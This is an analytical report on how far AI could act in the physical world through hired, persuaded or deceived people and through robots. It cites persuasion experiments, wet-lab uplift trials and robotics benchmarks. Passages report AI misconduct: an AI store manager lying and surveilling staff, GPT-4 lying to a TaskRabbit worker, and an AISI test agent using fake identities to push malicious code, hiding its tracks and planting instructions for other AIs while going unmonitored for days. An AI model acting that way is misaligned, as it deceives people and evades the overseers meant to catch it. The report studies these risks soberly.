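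## How AI can act in the physical world through people

Sceptics must also assume that an AI without robots would struggle to get people to do physical work for it. An AI that can send messages can reach billions of people with phones, so whether this is true depends on how many of them would do what it asked, how well they would do it and whom they would tell.

An AI can employ, persuade, deceive or coerce people, or help someone who already wants to do something but doesn't know how. Human organisers use the same methods, but they usually have a bank account and a legal identity, and can turn up in person.

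| Way of getting people to act | What the AI has to supply | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Employ them | Wages, a legal employer, clear instructions, a way to check the work | Identity checks, bad management, staff who refuse or leave |
| Persuade them | A channel to the person, reasons, some trust | People ignore the message, or the effect fades |
| Deceive or coerce them | A believable story or threat | Someone sees through it and warns others |
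| Make a willing person more able | Correct instructions and help with mistakes | The advice is wrong, or the person can't carry it out |

### AI agents as employers

Andon Labs, a startup that tests how AI agents run real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco in 2026 and left most of the decisions to an agent called Luna. According to the company's account, quoted by the trade site blooloop, Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. It also chose the products, prices and opening hours. Fortune (2026) describes a café run the same way, where the lead agent handled everything from the job advert to the offer when it needed a barista.

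Luna needed the company, which signed the three-year lease on the shop and, according to Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026), formally employs the two full-time workers. Luna claimed to have signed the lease itself, although the law required a human notary, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on reporting by NBC News. It also wrongly told a reporter that the shop sold tea. When looking for a painter on a contractor platform, it tried to hire one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with the country menu. It also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

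These mistakes are minor in a gift shop, but they would be serious in a project that had to stay secret or get a dangerous step right the first time. An employer also has to know whether the work has been done. Luna watched its staff through security cameras, and OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists this surveillance and the false statements as harms to the workers. Suppliers were harder to supervise. *On Running a Real Business*, a page Luna wrote for the shop's website, mentions vendors who stopped replying. A human manager could visit them in person, but Luna could only send another message or ask someone else to go.

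The shop is good evidence that an AI agent can fill and manage ordinary jobs with a company's backing. It is weak evidence about harmful work, because nobody has a reason to refuse to sell board games. An agent acting outside its instructions would have to find money and either pass identity checks or hide behind a person or firm, and its workers could quit or call the police. Contractor platforms lower these barriers for small jobs that look harmless, since client and worker may never meet. Whether AI-directed human labour could add up to serious economic output is a separate question, because that would take millions of workers rather than two.

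### How far persuasion goes

To persuade people to act, an AI doesn't have to pay them, but it does have to hold their attention and give them reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test, with four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. A program randomly matched each participant with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that chatted about something neutral. Participants didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

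In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. Compared with the control, random members of the public shifted the rating by 4.7 points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 7.2, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13. Forty-three of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They shifted the rating by 9.7 points, still about four points less than the AI.

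Changing a rating is very different from acting physically, so the experiment with real money is more relevant here. Eighteen professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. After the conversation, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Recruiting depends most on whether a person agrees at all, and the AI's lead was smaller on that measure. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

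The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it delivers. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants also rated the slower version as more human. An AI posing as a person may therefore have to give up its lead over the best human persuaders, although matching a champion debater in thousands of conversations at once would still be remarkable.

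The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. This matters mainly if the AI needs the same people to keep turning up for months, rather than to do one quick act before the effect fades. Repeated conversations might renew the effect, but the study did not test this.

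The study also didn't require anyone to do anything tiring, risky or illegal, and most people already approve of giving small change to a children's charity. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to chat with a stranger, whereas most people can delete a stranger's message. The experiments show that AI has a real advantage over skilled humans at persuasion, but skilled humans also find it very hard to talk strangers into serious crimes.

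### Deception and pressure

An AI doesn't have to tell people what a job is for. A courier who thinks a parcel contains printer parts has no moral reason to refuse to deliver it. Participants in the persuasion study were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

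In an early example, from tests before GPT-4's release in March 2023, the model, with help from its testers, got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve one of the online puzzles that keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. One lie was probably enough because the job was tiny and harmless in itself.

A more serious attempt took place in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the open internet, in 10 of the 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. To succeed, it needed a maintainer, one of the people who look after the project, to approve the change.

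The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files directly to people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. One member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment.

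The Record, a cybersecurity news site, points out that the agent relied mainly on deceiving people, whereas the agents in the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents had exploited technical weaknesses. An AI would need the same skill at deception to get people to do physical work for it. But the maintainer's job was to read code on a screen, so this case is evidence about getting someone's consent, not about getting physical work done.

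The test conditions also made the behaviour more likely. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. AISI can't say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. But the behaviour also occurred in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

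The maintainer's refusal supports the sceptics, but it is one refusal by someone whose role is to examine code from strangers. A shop assistant or courier has less reason to be suspicious and less training in what to look for. AISI also judged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

A coerced person, by contrast, knows they are acting against their will. The AI needs a credible threat, such as releasing private messages, which an agent that can break into computers might find. But a threatened person also knows that a crime is under way and has a strong motive to get help. Coercion is therefore better suited to a single quick act than to months of skilled work, which a resentful helper can easily spoil.

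### Whether advice becomes physical skill

Some people already want to do harm but may lack the ability. The sceptics' best argument that AI would not supply it rests on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, credits the idea to the philosopher Michael Polanyi and describes how its author picked up such knowledge over nearly three decades of work. A nurse can explain how to find a vein, but a student who has memorised the explanation will still miss it on the first few patients. If dangerous work depends on this kind of skill, an AI that can explain every textbook may not help a beginner much.

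It is debatable how much of this knowledge cannot be put into words. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already made parts of it easier to convey. For instance, a video can show a hand movement that a manual describes badly. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) goes further, but its experiments are about tutors responding to students' mistakes. Tutoring is a favourable case for a language model because most of a tutor's skill is choosing the right words.

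In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and set them five tasks, three of which formed a core sequence that models part of the work of producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in safety rules and, before the random assignment, in how to use a language model. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

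Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This trial is the most direct test so far of whether an AI's advice turns into physical ability, because it measured finished work. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so apart from chance differences the groups differed only in access to AI, and the assessors didn't know which group a sample came from. Written tests have given very different results. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

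A novice can fail to use much of what a model knows even before any physical work begins. On one written virology test, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with AI help 28%, and the latest models on their own between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Differences between the models may explain some of the gap between the novices with AI help and the models alone, but some of it must come from novices asking the wrong question or choosing the wrong answer.

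The trial's main result is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because only nine people across both groups succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis, after seeing the results, that pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI modestly reducing success or greatly increasing it, but probably not with a fivefold increase.

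The same model estimated a 1.32-fold gain for the whole core sequence, with an upper limit of 2.35. Even at that limit, roughly 85% of novices with AI would have failed. That failure rate would be unacceptable to an employer, but it could still worry someone concerned about mass casualties, since one success among many attempts could be enough. Novices with AI also tended to get further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which fits the idea that hand skills are easier to learn by watching.

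### Wrong advice and newer models

A later analysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), casts doubt on the idea that poor manual skill explains most of the failures. Researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and the think tank RAND went through the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked closely at one task that began with planning decisions people could make entirely on a computer. The original results suggested that 56 people in the AI group had got through this stage and that only 12 of them (21%) had then finished the task. But only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, so the hands-on part may have been about half as much of a barrier as it first seemed.

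The models had often given wrong advice at the planning stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. This weakens the sceptics' case, because better models can correct planning errors, and avoiding those errors takes no tacit knowledge. But 41% is an upper estimate for a single task, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed.

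Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* came closest in November 2026, when it introduced a set of 100 routine tasks that measure how well AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. No novices carry out the agents' advice, so the tasks can show that the advice has improved but not that people can follow it.

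The trial doesn't show what trained users could do either. Its participants had four hours of instruction in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work, so the models often couldn't see what was going wrong. People with some laboratory training would ask better questions and spot more bad answers, but they would also start from a higher level and might gain less. Without a trial on such people, nobody can say which effect is larger.

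The researchers also made the work easier than it would be for an attacker by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks and not asking anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. An attacker would have to find a laboratory and materials and complete the whole project without attracting attention. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* seem to have taken such obstacles into account. They thought that if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only about double, although a doubling would still be very serious.

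### Refusal, detection and the number of people

How well people protect against a harmful plan depends heavily on how many of them must understand it to carry it out. Suppose that each person who understands the plan has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plan with one such person stays secret 95% of the time. With 10 people that falls to 60%, and with 50 it falls to 8%. These numbers are only illustrative, because real people influence one another. A committed group such as Aum Shinrikyo can also keep secrets far better than strangers recruited online, but an AI that has to recruit strangers can't count on that kind of loyalty.

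Recruiting people adds a risk of exposure, because those who refuse also know about the request. If one stranger in 1,000 would agree to a plainly criminal job and one in 100 would report the offer, the AI should expect about ten reports for every helper it finds. Sending more messages would not improve that ratio, but better targeting or a more convincing cover story might.

An AI can avoid both problems by not telling helpers what their work is for, since they can't report what they don't know. This works for simple jobs such as deliveries, purchases and repairs. Skilled work is harder to disguise, because a specialist usually needs to know the purpose to fix what goes wrong, and may recognise it even if the AI hides it. The more difficult the physical task, the more the AI needs someone who understands it and is therefore in a good position to refuse.

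A refusal also matters more when nobody else can take the person's place. One software maintainer could block the malicious code, just as one officer on the Soviet submarine in 1962 could block the launch of a torpedo. A courier who refuses a parcel only delays it until another courier accepts it. When a person wants to cause harm and asks an AI for help, there is no reluctant human in the chain, so the refusal has to come from the AI model or its developer's filters, which the laboratory trial deliberately left out.

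People may discover too late that AI agents are acting outside their instructions. AISI's security staff contained the July incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had begun acting outside their instructions three days earlier. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the agents while they worked, and the alarm was raised by traffic through Tor, a network that hides where internet connections come from. Three days would be too short for most laboratory projects or for hiring a workforce, but long enough to persuade someone to flip a switch.

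For these reasons, acting through people looks most feasible for harms that need a few simple acts or one determined helper. It looks much less feasible for projects that need many skilled people to cooperate knowingly for months, as killing every last group of survivors probably would. These limits would protect far less against lasting control, because an AI that ran a society openly, with people following its orders because they accepted its authority, would not need secrecy.

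People also protect against harm only while they make the decisions. In the AISI tests, an agent planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up and carry out. If maintainers hand their reviews to such systems, an attacker will no longer need to convince a person.

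## What robots can do and what holds them back

An AI that controlled capable robots would not have to hire, persuade or deceive anyone, so it would avoid most of the obstacles people put in its way. The sceptics' argument relies on robots staying scarce or clumsy long after AI surpasses people at cognitive work. How likely that is depends on what robots can already do and whether better AI alone would make them much more capable.

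### Moravec's paradox and why robots might lag

The best-known reason to expect a lag is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. For a chess-playing robot, moving a piece is harder than choosing a winning move.

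Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Sight and movement have been evolving in animals for about a billion years, whereas he believed abstract thought might be less than 100,000 years old. On this account, people see and walk so well that they don't notice how difficult it is, and they find reasoning hard only because they are still bad at it. This may explain why people are better at walking than at logic, but we can't infer from it how long engineers will need to build a machine that walks well, because they don't have to repeat the evolutionary process.

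A more recent explanation is that training data is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, but there is no comparable record of people working with their hands. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, cites an Epoch AI finding that the largest models for handling objects were trained with about 1% of the computing power used to train leading AI models in other fields. Coefficient Giving concludes that developers are probably short of data rather than computing power. If so, the lag could shrink quickly once more robots are collecting data, or once simulations are good enough to replace some of that data.

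*Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* points out that Moravec's original claim was probably about how much computation each kind of task needs. The popular version makes the much broader claim that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that this broader version is a law. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Once those are left out, the remaining tasks are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other.

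Narayanan also points to computer vision, which people cited as an example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that advance dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Robotics could advance just as suddenly, so the paradox is a poor basis for a forecast. Robots may still lag today, but we can only know by how much if we measure their performance.

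### Laboratory, pilot and production

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded robots on 14 tasks for Epoch AI. For each task, they assessed the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They counted only robots that perceive, decide and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because those follow a script or a remote operator.

| Grade in February 2026 | Tasks | Evidence for one of them |
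|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments shown | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals | A robot held planks in position while a person did the screwing |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish | A robot turned a key about 5 times slower than a person, with no test on unfamiliar locks |
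| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Pilot deployment | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food | Paid deliveries in small zones of a handful of cities |
| Production deployment | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection | Over 99% reliability in warehouses, according to interviews with roboticists |

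The warehouse robots succeed partly because companies have arranged the work around them. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles anything from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people, can barely move sideways and calls for human help when it can't handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers on its own, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first. Nobody can keep a family kitchen arranged this way for long.

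A robot can be useful for part of a task even when the task as a whole gets a low grade. Robots from the startup DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed quality checks. Rivière and Denain still graded laundry as validated only in the laboratory, because no company had deployed a robot commercially for the full range of ordinary clothes. A laundry that handles only towels could use robots to save a lot of labour long before they can handle a household's mixed washing.

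Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day and a household robot can work while its owner is out. But a robot working 20 hours matches an eight-hour human shift only if it is no more than 2.5 times slower. A robot from the company Figure sorted packages about four times slower than an average worker, so in 20 hours it would do only five hours of human work. Speed therefore matters in a factory unless robots are cheap.

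Company demonstrations are weak evidence of reliability. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* shows a humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports that this took 61 actions in a row and that the company gave no error rates. A robot that got each action right 99% of the time, with no chance to correct mistakes, would complete the sequence in 54% of attempts. A robot could therefore fail too often for household use and still produce a successful video. The same caution applies to Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy*, although its two humanoids tidy a bedroom together in two minutes, much faster than in the bedroom demonstrations Rivière and Denain had seen.

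### General-purpose models in unfamiliar places

Rivière and Denain consider transfer, the ability to cope with new objects, places and tasks, the main bottleneck for robots. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this generalisation and describes it, rather than agility or dexterity, as the biggest challenge in robotics. To achieve transfer, developers now train general-purpose models on large amounts of varied data before training them on particular tasks. The startup trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes and showed it tidying bedrooms in other homes, though it often failed on the first try.

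Its successor, *π0.7* (2026), reports that the model enabled a robot to fold laundry without having seen the task before and to operate an espresso machine without further training. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes this as an early sign that robots can recombine skills they learned separately. In commercial use, success rates rose with each of three earlier model generations, according to a customer quoted by Physical Intelligence, but the customer still had a team ready to intervene remotely.

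In autumn 2026, researchers also began to control robots with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which is not specialised for robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey by the group Grid Robotics, collects the early results. On RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks at a robot workstation, Astra succeeded 66% of the time when it sent movement commands directly, compared with 51% for the best specialised model. On RobotWorld, a much broader simulated test, it succeeded only 19% of the time and solved none of the 11 tasks that involved walking or other locomotion. On another broad test, the best of nine models found the target object in 65% of attempts but completed the task in only 17%.

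Many of these simulations pause while the model chooses an action, unlike the real world. In one test on difficult routes, eight models safely completed 19.8% of attempts when the simulation paused for each decision and 0.7% when it kept running. Frontier models took seconds to tens of seconds per decision, and in one evaluation on a real robot, tasks took about 100 times as long as they would take a person. Such delays are acceptable for moving a cup across an empty table but too long for catching a cup that slips.

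Moving to an unfamiliar home also lowers the success rate. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulation of a domestic robot connected to household devices, tested Google's Gemma model on 174 pairings of a task with one of ten new homes. Gemma completed 42% of them, compared with 60% of the corresponding tasks in the main test house. It also took prohibited actions in 15 of the attempts in new homes, but none in the main house. In seven of the eight homes where the situation came up, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

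*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports a finding from Stanford's AI Index that robots still fail about 88% of household tasks. A company can still truthfully claim 95% success on T-shirts, because it chose that task and trained for it. For someone who wants a robot to take over a cleaner's whole job, the failure rate across many tasks is more relevant.

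### Whether the brain or the body is the bottleneck

Robots may fail because their software chooses the wrong movements, or because their hands, sensors, motors and batteries aren't good enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robots and self-driving cars, disagree about which matters more. Cotra thinks the main problem is software, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. Lee thinks that today's robot bodies also fall far short of what they would need to replace human workers.

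Some experiments support Cotra by showing that a robot's performance changed with its instructions or software while its body stayed the same. In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), a robot running π0.5 put an aubergine on a plate in four of five trials. When the instruction asked for a ratatouille ingredient instead of naming the aubergine, it failed all five. A system with better reasoning succeeded every time in both versions, so the difficulty was in understanding the request. With π0.7, a robot's success rate with an air fryer rose from 5% to 95% after about half an hour of improving the explanation of the task, according to a researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*. On one simulated test described in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, a previous-generation model scored 0.9% and Astra scored 22.5%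 with the same controls.

The usual training method also provides evidence about whether a robot's body limits what it can do. A person performs a task hundreds of times by controlling the robot remotely, and the model learns to imitate those examples. If the operator can do the task through the robot, its body must be good enough for that task, and the robot lacks only the control to do it alone. This reasoning doesn't apply to tasks at which the operator fails, for example because they can't feel what the robot is touching.

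The roboticist Rodney Brooks centres his argument in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) on touch. Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, points out that the smooth skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. He describes a filmed experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. When her fingertips were anaesthetised, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took four times as long.

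She did eventually light the match, and taking four times as long is within the usual range for today's robots. But she had learned the skill with a full sense of touch, and she could still feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her hand. When a reader pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who holds a job, Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's. He added that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and find the right object by feel, and that factory workers do similar things all day.

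Brooks argues more specifically that robots lack data about touch. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text, he says, because engineers already knew how to record and transmit them in a form that preserved what people need. They have no comparable way to record, store and replay touch. More video of people's hands would not fill this gap, so he thinks the companies that rely on video are collecting the wrong data.

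Events have already weakened part of this argument. Brooks had cited 15 "Olympic" tasks, devised by his colleague Benjie Holson, as examples of what humanoid robots couldn't do. Within months, robots from Physical Intelligence had inserted keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone, with no force sensing. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson admits that he "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do. However, Rivière and Denain put the average success rate on these tasks at around 52% and found no evidence that the robot could use other locks. Brooks had predicted this kind of skill, which works on one task but doesn't carry over to others. Figure, which he had criticised for relying on video, now also feeds touch signals into its model.

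The body also has to keep working. Brooks writes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that simple two-jawed grippers from the 1960s remain the standard robot hand. Lee gives the example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week of work, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals when cut. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile written for investors, describes an 11-month deployment at a BMW factory in which Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of operation. That is fewer hours than a full-time employee works in a year, but it exposed reliability problems in the forearm and wrist that led Figure to redesign the robot. Better AI would not have prevented the wear, though it might have helped engineers find a remedy sooner.

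Walking robots can also injure people nearby, because they stay upright by putting a lot of energy into their legs and still sometimes fall. Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy for the same movements, and he advises people to stay three metres away from a full-sized one while it walks. Until walking robots are safe to be near, they will be of little use for helping patients out of bed. The danger would be much less of an obstacle to somebody who intended to cause harm.

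Brooks has a commercial interest in this debate because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, and humanoid companies have one on the other side. The evidence so far suggests Cotra is right about many simple household tasks, where robots with crude hands keep improving as their software gets better. Brooks and Lee have the stronger case on work that depends on fine touch, and on whether a robot can do a job every day for years at a reasonable cost.

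### Delivery robots that worked early and spread slowly

Lee's favourite example is a physically simple robot. Six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University in Virginia, where Starship was delivering lunch with small boxes on wheels that drove at four miles an hour. They worked well, and Lee wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still rare in most places.

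Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects a combination of low profit margins, human labour for maintenance, and the engineering needed to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair. He doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough. His explanation fits Rivière and Denain's finding that wheeled delivery robots are reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Someone then has to fetch them, which is expensive relative to the value of a small food order.

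The example is good evidence that a working robot can take many years to change an industry. It is weaker evidence about physical danger or military power, because it mainly concerns whether a service is profitable. Cotra makes a similar distinction when she asks whether someone could build a great robotic hand for $100 million or whether nobody knows how.

Lee accepts that robots could be useful even with bad hands. If robots became cheap and reliable, he says, people could redesign machines with bigger knobs for them. An economy can therefore adapt work to suit robots as well as improve the robots, although rebuilding the world's equipment would also take time.

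### Why it matters which one is the limit

If control software is the bottleneck, a developer can send a better model to every compatible robot almost as soon as it is ready. Progress in cognitive AI would then quickly make existing robots much more physically capable and useful. Amazon alone has deployed over a million robots, most of which have limited autonomy. But software can't add fingers to a robot that grips with a suction cup, or make its battery last longer. If the body is the bottleneck, engineers have to design and test new parts, and factories have to produce them in large numbers. Cognitive AI might speed up that work too, but the parts would still have to be physically made and installed.

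Training data falls between the two. A more capable model may learn from fewer examples, but someone still has to collect them with real robots or produce them in a realistic simulation. Speed is another partial exception, since a model that reasons better may take longer to decide.

A large model can get around the speed problem by supervising a smaller, faster model that controls the arm. Anthropic found that newer general models have become better at this. Supervision by the best ones still led to slightly worse results on tasks the smaller model could already do alone, but it improved results on tasks the smaller model couldn't do alone.

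### Machines that don't need hands

Robots can do many physical tasks that don't involve gripping anything delicate. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. This is why navigation is the most mature area in their evaluation. Caterpillar and Komatsu have deployed thousands of self-driving trucks that work around the clock in remote mines with little human oversight. A $45,000 underwater vehicle can inspect pipes at depths of up to 300 metres. NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, which is too far away for anyone to steer it in real time.

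Machines have made the most progress in perception and mobility since Moravec wrote about them. Most of the remaining difficulty is in handling objects. Even there, car factory robots without dexterous hands have welded the same joint thousands of times, because each car arrives in the same position.

A vehicle that can carry something to a place may be enough to cause severe harm. *Coefficient Giving* treats military drones and humanoids as separate areas of robotics, and it warns that systems far short of a robot army could pose catastrophic risks, for example if they could carry out targeted attacks on world leaders. An intruder who took over existing vehicles would not have to solve the problems with robotic hands. But high-endurance drones and underwater vehicles typically run for about two hours, and people still load, charge and repair most of them. These limits would hamper a long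 campaign much more than a single attack.

Using robots also removes some of the people who might refuse to take part in something harmful, and leaves it to the AI controlling the robots to refuse in their place. In an experiment described in *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, six frontier models refused 72% of harmful requests sent as text. When the same models controlled a real robot, they refused in only 18% of trials.

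## Whether cognitive AI could build its own physical capability

Designing a gearbox, planning a factory and writing control software are mostly cognitive tasks, so an AI that did them better than people could make capable robots arrive sooner. Sceptics who point to the weakness of today's robots usually treat progress in robotics as separate from progress in cognitive AI. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI-driven progress in robotics could lead to an industrial explosion, in which physical production accelerates because automated factories and robots build more of themselves.

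Those who think cognitive AI could build its own physical capability expect three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers and build more robots, and eventually very small machines build almost anything. Like the sceptics, they think machines will take over physical work later than cognitive work, because physical tasks vary more and data about them is expensive to collect. The two sides disagree about how long the delay would last.

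### A tenfold increase with human workers

AI could direct human workers without needing any robots. Workers would wear phones or other sensors so that an AI could watch them work and advise each of them in real time. It would also plan production for whole factories and coordinate large projects. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* argues that this could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

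They get this figure by multiplying three rough estimates. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm, and AI management might bring the others up to their level. Office workers who lost their jobs to AI might also switch to manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplying 2, 3 and 2 gives 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

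A firm may be more productive partly because it hires better workers, so multiplying the first two estimates may count some of the same gain twice. The third estimate depends on what counts as manual work. Dingel and Neiman estimate that people could do 37% of American jobs from home. If everyone in those jobs moved into the other 63%, the workforce in those other jobs would grow by only 59%. If they all moved into factories and building sites, the workforce there could more than double, because factories and building sites employ far fewer people than offices do.

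Workers would also have to develop the skill to carry out the AI's advice. In the 2025 trial with laboratory novices, AI help did not clearly improve performance, although an AI that watched every movement might help more than a chatbot.

The biggest problem with the tenfold figure is that workers need materials, machines and power. Making ten times as many cars takes nearly ten times as much steel, however well an AI manages the assembly line. The figure therefore makes more sense as an estimate of how productive labour could become than as a forecast of output.

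### How fast robots could copy themselves

Once robots can do all the physical work, including making more robots, their number no longer depends on the number of people. Mines, power plants and factories, each producing something the others need, would together make new robots, so no single robot would have to copy itself.

Davidson and Hadshar make two estimates of the initial doubling time, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited cognitive labour from AI. One starts from American manufacturing, which in 2022 produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of its buildings and equipment. If all of that value were new buildings and equipment, the sector could reproduce its existing stock in about two years. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster, which lowers the estimate to a year or less.

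The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night as well as the best workers might do six times as much, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But today's robot prices include only a small part of the cost of a factory, because manufacturers spread that cost over many years. Rapid growth would require new factories immediately, and building them takes time. Accounting for the factories' cost and building time raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one.

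In the main text the two researchers settle on roughly a year, but they end the appendix with "a few years, rather than months or decades". That difference is enormous over a decade. Suppose that a country starts with 1 million robots and all the industry needed to make them:

| Time to double | Doublings in ten years | Robots after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 1,024 million |
| 2 years | 5 | 32 million |
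| 4 years | 2.5 | 5.7 million |

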